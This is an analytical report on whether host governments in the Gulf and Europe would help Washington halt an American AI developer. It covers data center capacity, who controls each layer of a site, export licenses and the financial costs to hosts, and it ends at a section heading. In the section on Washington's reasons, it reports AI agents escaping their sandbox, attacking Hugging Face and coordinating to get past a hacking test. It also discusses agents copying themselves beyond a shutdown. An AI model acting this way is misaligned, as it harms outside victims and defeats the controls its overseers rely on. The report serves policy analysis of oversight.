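# Would Gulf and European host states join US-led action against an AI developer?

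## The decision a host government would face

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI train large AI models and sell access to them. This requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centers that house them. The industry usually measures compute by the electricity it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Most of the compute used by the leading American developers is in the United States, but some is abroad, and companies are building much more in the Gulf and Europe.

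A host state is a country with such a data center on its territory. Suppose the US government decides to halt a developer because one of its systems has caused damage or seems about to, or because the company has fallen out with the White House. In the United States, officials could deal directly with the developer and its data centers. For a site near Abu Dhabi or in the Norwegian Arctic, they would probably want help from the local government, which could agree, stall, or refuse.

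No host government has yet received a request of this kind. The nearest thing to a precedent, the US order of June 2026 against Anthropic, did not involve such a request. Any claim about what the Emirates or Norway would do is therefore an inference from what each has at stake and how it has answered other American requests.

### Where the compute stands

In GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains why an American company might put its chips thousands of miles away: training a model takes enormous amounts of electricity but can happen almost anywhere, while inference (answering users' prompts with a finished model) has to happen closer to the users. Stopping a training site would therefore deprive the developer of a future model, while stopping an inference site would cut off people who are using a model today.

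Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated most of the capacity figures below from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its estimates cover only the power for the computing equipment; a whole facility needs 20–50% more.

| Host | Largest site | Developer or tenant | Operator or builder | Running | Announced or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | G42 (likely chip owner), Khazna (builder) | 0 MW at the last estimate | 200 MW due December 2026; 1,000 MW around January 2028 |
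| Saudi Arabia | Humain's new Nvidia clusters | Unnamed US customer for 50 MW | Humain | None confirmed | 14 MW from late 2026; 70 MW from mid-2027 |
| UK | Loughton, Essex | Microsoft (expected) | Nscale | 0 MW | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW |
| Norway (running) | Øvrebø | CoreWeave; OpenAI possibly its customer | CoreWeave | 42 MW | No increase projected |
| Norway (under construction) | Narvik | Microsoft (likely) | Nscale | 0 MW | 92 MW by the end of 2026; 230 MW campus |
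| France | No site in Epoch AI's overview | – | – | No figure | No figure |
| Portugal | Sines | Microsoft | Start Campus (site), Nscale (chips) | 33 MW | 233 MW in 2027; 1.2 GW by 2030 |

The Emirati row needs care because people often confuse two projects. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the UAE-US AI Campus is a master plan for up to 5 GW, and Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Everything beyond that phase is only planned. It is unclear how much of the first phase is running. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive of the builder, Khazna, said in August that two 100 MW buildings already had their walls and roofs and that customers would get their capacity this year.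 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in late November, lists running capacity as zero and projects 200 MW for December, but its latest satellite image is a year old.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain, the AI company of the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, agreed with the chip maker Nvidia in autumn 2026 on up to 84 MW of capacity, according to The National. An American client should get 50 MW of this from June 2027. Neither company has named the client, and the 2027 capacity still depends on final agreements. Humain plans to reach 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

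In Europe, the leases are mostly held by companies other than AI developers. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* lists Nscale, a British start-up, as the owner of the chips at Sines and Microsoft as their user. The trade outlet Capacity reports that the first building there is full and that Nscale will get another 200 MW at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists OpenAI as a user of the Norwegian site that is already running, but marks this as speculative.

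OpenAI's role in Narvik is even less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped a site in Norway, and ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that Microsoft would rent the Narvik capacity in its place. Two months later, Perrigo (2026) reported from the building site for TIME, in *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost*, that the complex was meant for Microsoft "and its customer, OpenAI". Both accounts can be true, since a developer that gives up its own lease can still rent the same chips through a cloud company. A Norwegian minister who wanted to know whether OpenAI's models ran in Narvik would have to ask Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* found no building in operation there as of July.

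Announced dates also slip. Nscale first planned to open its British site, Loughton, in the last quarter of 2026. Converge Digest later gave the first quarter of 2027. Capacity, citing The Telegraph, reports that Nscale has since learned that the grid cannot supply the site in time to open next year. OpenAI's separate plan for British compute, Stargate UK, has been on hold since April because of energy costs.

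Epoch AI's overview lists no site in France, so for now a request to the French government would concern things that don't require a large data center, such as information or a promise not to let the developer relocate there.

The sites in the table that are certainly running total 75 MW, about half a percent of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. The five largest tracked sites are all American. If Washington halted a developer tomorrow and any one of these hosts refused to join in, the developer would have little left to train on. That would change if Stargate UAE reached 1 GW, close to the size of the world's second-largest site today, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic (1,037 MW). Even now, the numbers are less reassuring than they look, because a site too small to train a leading model can still run many copies of a finished one. Models can also run in ordinary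 cloud data centers, which the table does not include and which Amazon, for one, has in the Emirates.

### What Washington could ask for

The possible requests start with something a mid-level official could settle in a phone call. From mildest to strongest:

1. Share information. The host tells Washington who rents the chips at a site, how much power they draw and what it knows about the work running on them.
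2. Stop expansion. The host holds back building permits, grid connections or newly delivered chips. Whatever already runs goes on running.
3. Halt named workloads. The operator (the company that runs the data center day to day) ends a particular training run or stops serving a particular model, and leaves its other customers alone.
4. Cut power to a site. Everything in the building stops, including the work of tenants who have nothing to do with the quarrel.
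5. Preserve or hand over model files. These hold a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Preserving them means making sure that nobody deletes or moves them. Handing them over gives a foreign government the developer's main asset.
6. Deny the developer a refuge. The host promises not to let the company bring its staff, files or business there and carry on out of Washington's reach.

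The requests are ordered by how much they demand of the host, not by how much they would do about a dangerous system. Stopping expansion is easy for a host to grant but has no effect on a model that is already running. Most emergencies would probably require halting a named workload, but somebody first has to find it, and the Narvik case suggests that this could take a while.

Cutting power requires no such knowledge, because a government can find the building and send people to it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) notes that data centers for leading models draw hundreds of megawatts at known addresses, and that each concentrates tens of thousands of processors in one building. Disconnecting the grid would not be enough at Narvik, where Epoch AI's satellite images show crews installing backup generators beside the first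 hall. In the Emirates, a shutdown may become slower as the government protects sites from missiles. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in March 2026, and The National, citing Reuters, reports that the government is now reworking the 5 GW campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with duplicated power and cooling.

Handing over files ranks above cutting power because a host can restore power the next day but can never take back a copy. The refuge request comes last because it has no end date and the host may want the developer it would be turning away. A state that wants sovereign AI, meaning AI systems and compute that no foreign government can switch off, might see a leading developer looking to relocate as a rare opportunity.

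A host could easily grant the first two requests and refuse the fifth, so whether Norway would join depends on what it is asked to do.

### Why Washington's reason matters

The same request would look very different to a host depending on what set it off.

Publicly visible harm is the easiest case to put to a foreign government, and an incident in July 2026 is a real example. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, chiefly an unreleased one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, investigated independently. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly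 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

If Washington had asked a host government for help at that point, the host would not have had to rely on Washington's word, because a victim outside OpenAI had its own records and OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged the incident on 21 July.

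A host has much less to go on when the evidence of danger is secret. The same incident offers a plausible example at an earlier stage. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the company's technical report dates the behaviour behind the break-in to May, more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. If US officials had seen those records in June and asked Abu Dhabi or Oslo to shut the model down, they would have been asking before anyone outside the company had come to harm. Their evidence would have been internal logs, perhaps alongside intelligence that Washington was unwilling to show in full. The warning would have been right, but the host could not have known that, and plenty of odd behaviour in tests presumably leads nowhere. It would have been reasonable for the host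 to ask to see the evidence first, though this might have used up the time in which a halt could still prevent the attack.

A host has the most reason to resist when the quarrel is political or commercial. In November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that keep building data centers abroad. According to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, he singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland. So far this is only a threat, and Trump admitted that he had not discussed it with his officials. If it became policy, Washington would in effect be asking Finland to stop expansion, the second request on the list, and a Finnish government that complied would be helping to drive investment from its own country.

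Trump also gave a security reason, that Chinese interests could gain control of American infrastructure abroad. Real requests will often combine commercial and security motives, and the host will act on its own judgment of the motive, whatever reason Washington gives. A government that remembers the Finnish case may well suspect a commercial purpose behind a later warning that is sincere.

### Joining, delaying and refusing

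A host joins if it does what Washington asks within the time requested. It delays if it bargains or investigates first. It refuses if it declines the request or shelters the developer.

The definition includes a time limit. If Washington asks at noon for an operator to end a training run by midnight, and the host government agrees on the third day, that counts as a delay, even if the minister describes it as full cooperation. A host may also delay without wanting to obstruct, for instance because its law offers no quicker route, and outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from a polite refusal.

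Whether a delay does damage depends on the request and the reason for it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, so a government that took a week to consult its lawyers would have answered after it was over. Some of the available time also passes before anyone can make a request. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI from a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had traced stolen credentials in its internal investigation and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. It realised that its own agents were the attackers only when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials. If a developer can be that late to recognise its own role in an attack, a host government would probably not hear of an emergency until it was well under way.

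A delay of a few hours could matter most when a system has reached the internet, as OpenAI's agents had. Such a system could in principle copy its files to outside machines or leave programs running there, and cutting power to the original site would then no longer stop it. None of the accounts of the July incident cited here describes the agents copying their own weights. The request to preserve files is also urgent, because someone can delete or move them in minutes.

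Little of this applies to a request to stop expansion. Epoch AI estimates that a 100 MW building at Stargate UAE takes about a year and a half to build, so a host could take a month to decide whether to freeze construction with almost no harm to Washington's aims.

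## Whether Washington needs the host's consent

Washington often does not need the host's consent, because an American developer can usually stop its own model remotely. An order to the company can halt a system near Abu Dhabi without anyone there doing anything. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect through the company. Washington needs the host when the developer cannot or will not stop the system and no other American company can.

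### Who controls each layer

A data center consists of layers, and different people control them under different laws.

| Layer | Who can stop it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, by ending a training run or withdrawing the model from users | US law, for an American developer |
| Cloud software, which assigns chips to customers | The cloud company, by suspending the customer | US law, for an American company such as Oracle or Microsoft |
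| Operator | The staff who run the site day to day | The host's law, and US law too if the operator is American |
| Chips | Their owner, by switching them off | The host's law for their use; US export law for shipping or transferring them |
| Building | The owner or the local police | The host's law |
| Electricity | The utility, the grid company and whoever runs the backup generators | The host's law |

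A model stops running if any layer it depends on is shut off, so Washington needs only one cooperative party in the right place. But only the developer, the cloud company or the operator can halt a specific workload; a utility would have to cut power to the whole site.

Gulf governments have unusually tight control over electricity. The National reports that state-backed entities in the Emirates plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, and that companies there cannot yet sign their own agreements to buy power from producers. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund is lending up to SR1.4 billion (about $370 million) for the substations, transmission equipment and grid connections of Humain's data centers, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

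### What revoking an export license does

An export license is US government permission to ship controlled goods, including advanced AI chips, to a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system, but it cannot turn off a foreign data center by revoking the license for its chips.

According to the July 2026 rule on chips for the Emirates, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026), a company needs a license or a place on a list of approved recipients before anyone can export the chips to it, re-export them to it from a third country, or transfer them to it from another company inside the Emirates. The controls also cover some related software and technical know-how. A company that lost its permission would get no new chips or replacements for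 broken ones, and suppliers would have to withhold any support that involved controlled software or know-how. The company also could not lawfully transfer its installed chips to an unapproved company in the Emirates.

The rule does not require owners to switch off chips they already have, and it gives Washington no technical means of switching them off remotely. After a revocation, the cluster would keep running and lose capacity as parts failed, probably over months or years. Revocation would therefore strongly hinder the expansion of Stargate UAE to 1 GW but do almost nothing to stop an attack that lasts six days.

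Individual approvals may carry stricter terms than the public rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that G42 and Humain each received approval for computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Those requirements could conceivably cover chips already installed. But if an owner ignored them, Washington could only punish the owner afterwards, and someone at the site would still have to turn the machines off.

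What Washington could revoke depends on the country. Saudi buyers need chip export licenses. G42 and its cloud division Core42 can buy without them until 6 April 2027, so Washington would have to take them off the approved list. For Norway, Portugal and the UK, there is currently no license to revoke. US rules require a license for the most advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries, which don't include these three, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in some of those countries. Washington could begin enforcing the requirement in Europe, but that would be a much bigger step than cancelling one company's license.

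### Four cases

**The developer obeys.** Its staff in the United States end the training run or withdraw the model, including at foreign sites. This is the most likely case because a leading American developer has most of its chips, staff and money within reach of American courts. The host government might learn of the halt from the news. It could protest, but it has no practical way to make an unwilling company serve its model.

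If the developer thinks the order is political and ignores it while it sues, Washington can order the American company that runs the cloud software or the site to suspend the developer's account. If the company obeys, Washington still doesn't need the host's permission. But the company's local staff must also obey local law, so the host could side with the developer by forbidding them to suspend the account.

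**The developer resists, and the operator belongs to the host state or is a local firm.** The host government decides the outcome in this case, because no American company controls the developer's access to the machines. The operator may care a great deal about Washington's goodwill, but an American order doesn't bind it as it would bind Oracle. A state-owned operator will do what its government decides. A private one may comply voluntarily unless its government forbids it, and if it refuses, only its government can compel it.

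If the host government backs the developer, it tells the operator to carry on, guards the data center and keeps the power on. Washington can still stop chip deliveries, impose sanctions and apply diplomatic pressure, but these all take time. The host has to act quickly, however, because an American cloud company could cut the developer off before ministers decide. The host would then have the chips but no working system, unless the developer still had a copy of the weights and someone could rebuild the software around it.

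In the first two cases, Washington can act without the host's help except when it needs physical access or policing. American investigators cannot enter a data center in Narvik, seize a server or question an engineer without Norwegian permission. They might want to do so even if the developer cooperates, for example to check that a model really has stopped. Only the host can promise to deny a developer refuge, whoever runs the data center.

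### Stargate UAE

The partners' joint announcement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), states that G42 builds the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle operate it. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 pays for the buildings and that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

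G42 probably owns the chips as well. Washington approved their export to G42, and according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42's chief executive said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate online. So American companies control the model and the cloud software and handle day-to-day operation, while the building, the electricity and probably the chips are under Emirati control. In practice, asking G42 for help would mean asking the Emirati government.

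Washington would not need the host's consent if OpenAI obeyed an American order. If OpenAI resisted, Washington would turn to Oracle, but the announcement names both companies as operators without dividing the work between them. Whether Oracle could shut out OpenAI on its own depends on their contract and on who holds the administrator accounts. If Oracle could not, the decision would fall to G42 and therefore to Abu Dhabi.

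American officials do have a view into the site through G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), the compliance system under which the company uses American chips. G42 describes it as a secure computing framework developed with guidance from both governments. The RTE restricts who can enter the halls or log in and requires G42 to screen staff, monitor and log activity, and keep regulated use separate. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department calling it "already operational" this spring.

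G42 also plans a "common operating picture", a system that would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and would track their use cryptographically. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that US policymakers could use it to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. But in the spring the State Department described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the idea, so officials may not have access to such a system yet. They do have other sources of information. Microsoft gained the right to audit G42's use of Microsoft's technology when it invested in the company in 2024, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates.

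All of this gives Washington information. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, so Washington would have a contact, but neither G42's description nor the officials' statements mention an American power to stop a workload. The system is meant to catch unauthorized users, above all Chinese ones. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1 of new* (2025), the US Commerce Department's announcement of the campus, reserves the compute there for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, with checks on who the customers are. A dangerous OpenAI model run by OpenAI's own staff on approved chips would presumably pass all of these checks.

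The RTE would still be useful if Abu Dhabi agreed to help. G42's logs should show which machines a customer is using, and this could shorten the search needed before halting a named workload.

The Emirati share of the stack may shrink. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. Export control specialists quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they didn't know whether this meant registering in an American state, selling a majority stake or something in between. G42 told the outlet only that it already has substantial American ties and complies with all requirements. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports exploratory talks about a majority sale. Washington could give an American owner orders about the chips and the building. But the employees on site would still be subject to Emirati law, and the police and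 the power supply would remain Emirati.

### The planned Humain and xAI site

Elon Musk announced in November 2025 that xAI would develop a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, using Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). It would be xAI's first data center outside the United States. The site is still a plan, though EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) listed it among Humain's commitments this October.

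The announcements don't settle whether xAI or Humain would operate the site. If xAI ran it, Washington would have no separate US operator, such as Oracle, to turn to when xAI refused an order. If Humain ran it, the operator would belong to the Saudi state. Arab News reports that the Public Investment Fund holds 51% of Humain and the oil company Saudi Aramco has held the other 49% since 1 November. Either way, Riyadh's answer would be decisive as soon as xAI resisted.

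Riyadh would also have money in the company it was being asked to act against. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in January 2026, according to the Observer, shortly before xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX. This investment makes it more plausible that the Saudi government would back the developer. But SpaceX earns a good deal from US government contracts, which gives Musk a strong reason to obey Washington in the first place.

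At another Saudi project, Washington would have even fewer American companies to turn to. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW as it grows its* (2026), the local firm DataVolt will own and operate the data center it is developing with Humain at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, and the Amsterdam-based cloud provider Nebius has signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 MW. If an American developer rented chips there from Nebius and then resisted an order, Washington would be dealing with a foreign cloud provider and a foreign data center operator.

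### A European site run by Nscale

If a developer were running a model at Sines as Microsoft's customer and refused to stop, Microsoft could close its account. Nscale might notice only that some of its chips had gone idle, and the Portuguese government might not notice anything. The same would apply at Narvik if OpenAI turned out to be using the site through Microsoft.

Nscale's own decision would matter if it rented European chips directly to a developer. It already has such a deal in America. Koopman (2026), in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*, reports that Anthropic agreed in August to lease capacity in West Virginia for six years for $44.6 billion, and that the two companies were discussing another 460 MW on the same campus. She also reports that Microsoft has withdrawn from Loughton. If an AI developer took Microsoft's place there, a British operator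 would be supplying it from a UK site with no American cloud company in between.

The British government would not control Nscale as Abu Dhabi controls G42. Nscale is a private company, so ministers would need a legal basis for ordering it to shut a customer down or keep one running. It also has a lot to lose in America, including the Anthropic business and, according to Koopman, Nvidia's backing and a planned New York stock market listing. Nscale might well comply with an informal request from Washington before the British government had taken a position. The government's decision would then matter only if it forbade Nscale to comply in time, or if Nscale refused and Washington asked the government to compel it.

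### Does American reach make host governments irrelevant?

There is a reasonable case that Washington does not need the host's consent. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) points out that the chips in the Gulf's new data centers are American and licensed, and that much of the software running on them comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. In Europe, Microsoft is the main tenant at the most important sites. A host that defied Washington would have to rely on equipment it could neither replace nor easily maintain.

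This argument is good for the long run and for developers that obey, but much weaker for a system that is already running with the host's support. Suppose Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW, OpenAI rejects an American order, and Abu Dhabi offers to protect the company. Oracle withdraws and Nvidia stops deliveries, but G42 still has the installed chips, the state still supplies the electricity, and the model's weights may already be on site. Core42, which runs its own cloud business, could try to take over Oracle's work. It might need weeks and do the job badly. The arrangement could well break American export rules, but Emirati police would not enforce them. The Emirates would suffer heavily for this and would probably not choose it, but Washington could not prevent it by revoking a license.

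A more likely reason to need the host is that the developer wants to obey but can't. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face left copies of a model running at a cloud firm in Oslo or Riyadh, OpenAI could not shut them down even if ordered to. The cloud firm would have to find and stop them. If it refused or did not respond, Washington would need the host's police.

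## What a shutdown would cost the host

A host government that helps halt a developer could lose income from the site, value in any shares it owns, and future tenants, and it might have to compensate companies that lose money. The lost income is the easiest of these to estimate and, for a halt of a few weeks, probably one of the smallest.

A host deciding whether to join should count only the losses that its decision would change. If OpenAI obeyed an American shutdown order, its chips in Abu Dhabi would sit idle and its valuation would fall whatever the Emirati government did. The host's decision therefore affects the losses mainly when Washington needs the host's help.

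### Income from the halted site

The most useful public figure for a Gulf site comes from Saudi Arabia, where Humain agreed in August 2026 to build a 250 MW data center with Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power and runs open-source models for its customers. Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives the expected revenue as $5 billion a year, a figure Together AI gave the New York Times. In their own announcement, the two companies expect "over $5 billion in gross annualized revenue" in the partnership's first year. "Annualized" probably means that they would reach a monthly rate that adds up to $5 billion over twelve months, so they may collect less than that in the first year.

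Dividing $5 billion by 250 MW gives $20 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the 200 MW due at Stargate UAE in December would bring in $4 billion a year. A 30-day halt would eliminate about $330 million of that.

Anthropic's August contract with Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion over six years, allows a rough check. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract* puts the capacity at around 460 MW, which works out to about $16 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, an operator would lose about $265 million from the same halt. This lower figure is probably the better guide to an operator's income, because it is based on what a leading developer pays for compute. Together AI's figure seems to be what its own customers would pay.

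The $330 million is an upper bound on the host's lost income, since the host receives only part of the tenant's revenue. Together AI will keep some of the $5 billion, and the announcement doesn't include the split. If Humain received half, a 30-day halt of 200 MW would cost it $165 million. The Saudi state, as Humain's owner, would bear nearly all of that loss. A government that only taxed a private operator would lose far less.

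The estimate also assumes that the site is fully used. Techstrong IT reports that Together AI is to get 120,000 chips, so $5 billion a year is about $4.75 per chip per hour if no chip is ever idle. If Stargate UAE were halted before its first chips were running, no current income would be lost.

A Gulf government could easily absorb a cost of a few hundred million dollars; the Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. A halt with no end date would be harder to absorb, because the maximum cost of shutting down 200 MW rises to $4 billion after a year.

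### Who pays while the chips are idle

The operator's loss of rent may depend on who stops the work. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that many portions of its compute agreements can't be cancelled or require payment regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If OpenAI had similar terms in Abu Dhabi and stopped its own model, the chips would still be available and OpenAI would still owe the rent.

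If the Emirati government cut the power, G42 would no longer be supplying what it had promised, and OpenAI might be entitled to stop paying. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) reports that what Nscale collects under its contracts with Anthropic depends on delivery and on the service being available. The terms at Gulf sites may differ. But if they are at all similar, an operator has good reason to ask that the developer end the workload itself, and to resist a power cut that would also put the operator in breach with every other tenant in the building.

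Many commercial contracts excuse a company that can't perform because of a government order. Tenants who couldn't recover their losses from the operator might then seek compensation from the government that gave the order. This would matter less in the Gulf than in Europe, because a claim against Humain is already close to a claim against the Saudi state.

A foreign company might also have a claim under an investment treaty. In these treaties, states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to seize their property without compensation, and they often let an investor take a government to an international tribunal. As of 2025 the United States had no bilateral investment treaty in force with the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Norway, Portugal or the UK, so an American company would probably need to have invested through a subsidiary in a third country that had a suitable treaty with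 the host.

Many treaties also make exceptions for essential security, although tribunals have disagreed about how much these cover. A host would have a fairly strong defense if it stopped a system in the middle of an attack, but a weaker one if it shut down a profitable business because the company's chief executive had quarrelled with the White House.

Such cases take years, so the prospect of one is more likely to slow a government down than to change its mind. Its lawyers might advise it not to act until Washington promises in writing to cover any claims. Washington could afford to cover a month-long halt, but negotiating the promise could easily take longer than the emergency.

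### Future tenants

Humain stands to lose more if a shutdown deters future tenants. It aims to reach 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants it to depend less on its shareholders' money, according to EnterpriseAM. It plans to sign customers before building, then use their contracts to attract lenders and outside investors. Humain is also trying to set up a domestic data-center fund, with an initial target of $2.5 billion.

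This plan is at an early stage. Arab News reports that Humain has signed loans of up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund. The loans follow a non-binding framework from January for up to $1.2 billion, and the part that pays for chips covers only about 25 MW. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. The preliminary agreement with Nebius would make it the customer for half of the capacity now under construction at Oxagon.

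If a shutdown drove away one tenant the size of Together AI for a year, Humain and that tenant would forgo up to $5 billion between them, about fifteen times the cost of the 30-day halt. Humain might also pay more for its loans, since lenders would be relying on rent that a government had shown it could interrupt. Investors are already nervous about the chip-rental business. EconoTimes, citing CNBC, reports that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell 28% and 27% in the month before 20 October amid worries about debt.

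It's less clear that joining Washington would scare tenants more than refusing would. Many of Humain's current and planned partners are American. Besides Together AI, HUMAIN (2025) named xAI and Amazon, which plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. These companies already have to obey American orders at home, so the Saudi government would add little to their risk by following Washington's lead, but could lose access to the chips they came for by defying it. Customers from elsewhere might well worry more about Saudi cooperation with Washington, especially if they had chosen a Gulf site to be less exposed to American decisions.

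The extent of the shutdown would matter too. If the operator ended one tenant's training run and left the other tenants' machines running, they would have little to complain about. But if the government cut power to the whole building, every tenant would know that a dispute it had no part in could stop its business.

Tenants' reactions would also depend on Washington's reason for acting. Local opposition to data centers in the United States was part of the background to Together AI's move, according to Techstrong IT and the Washington Examiner. A company that goes abroad partly to avoid obstruction at home would presumably be alarmed if its new host closed a site over a political quarrel, but a quick response to a real attack might reassure it.

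Tenants in the region have also tolerated serious disruption already. Amazon said in September that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its damaged Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people, and that Saudi Arabia then postponed its flagship investment conference. Humain announced its expanded deal with Nvidia twelve days after the attack. Companies that keep signing contracts under these conditions probably wouldn't leave because of one short, well-explained halt.

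### Shares in the developers

Gulf states, through their investment funds, own parts of the companies that Washington might ask them to act against. The Observer reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and EnterpriseAM also lists investment vehicles linked to Mubadala and IHC, two other large Abu Dhabi investors, among Anthropic's backers. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has joined three Anthropic rounds since September 2025, according to Zawya, most recently one that valued the company at $965 billion.

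The Saudi holding is easier to value. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI became shares in SpaceX when the companies merged, and Haqqin.az, an Azerbaijani news site, puts the stake at 0.24%. SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. If Humain kept its shares, they were worth a little over $4 billion at that price. The merger also made the stake less sensitive to a halt, since SpaceX would still have its rocket business if xAI's models stopped running.

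On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It contains detailed accounts, the company's control structure and its main compute contracts. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the contracts with named suppliers to roughly $637 billion, and none of those suppliers is a Gulf operator.

The S-1 doesn't show how much Gulf investors own. EnterpriseAM reports that none of them held the 5% that requires disclosure, and that the filing mentions the Gulf only in a note on where the shares can be marketed. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close on 19 November, its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Five percent of that is $65 billion, so each Gulf investor's stake could be worth anything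 from a trivial sum to tens of billions.

Even a small stake could matter more than the rent. A fund that owned 0.25% of Anthropic would lose about $325 million if the shares fell by 10%, roughly the same as the upper bound for the 30-day halt. An investor could have bought a slightly larger stake for $1 billion in the February round.

A host government with a stake in the developer has a reason to delay, because the developer and Washington might settle before the host has to do anything. It would be easy to overstate how much this matters, though.

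Anthropic's share price would fall when Washington announced its order, and a refusal from Abu Dhabi would do little to restore it. If the system were dangerous, a shareholder might want it stopped quickly. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A Gulf fund also could not use its votes to make Anthropic give way, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

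A host state with a stake in the target's rivals has a reason to join, since customers who lose one model will look for another. Saudi Arabia might see some advantage in a halt of OpenAI, which competes with the xAI business that Humain partly owns through SpaceX. A halt of Anthropic would be less welcome because SpaceX would lose a very large customer. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX under a $45 billion agreement, according to Mint's *Anthropic eyes second $45 billion Nscale deal*.

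MGX has money in all three developers, so it benefits from whatever keeps investors confident in the whole sector. That confidence is fragile. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, although no one had halted a developer. After a visible attack, a fast and limited shutdown would probably calm investors. In a political quarrel, MGX might prefer Abu Dhabi to hold out for a settlement, because helping Washington would suggest that any of MGX's other holdings could be shut down next.

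### Why European governments have less money at stake

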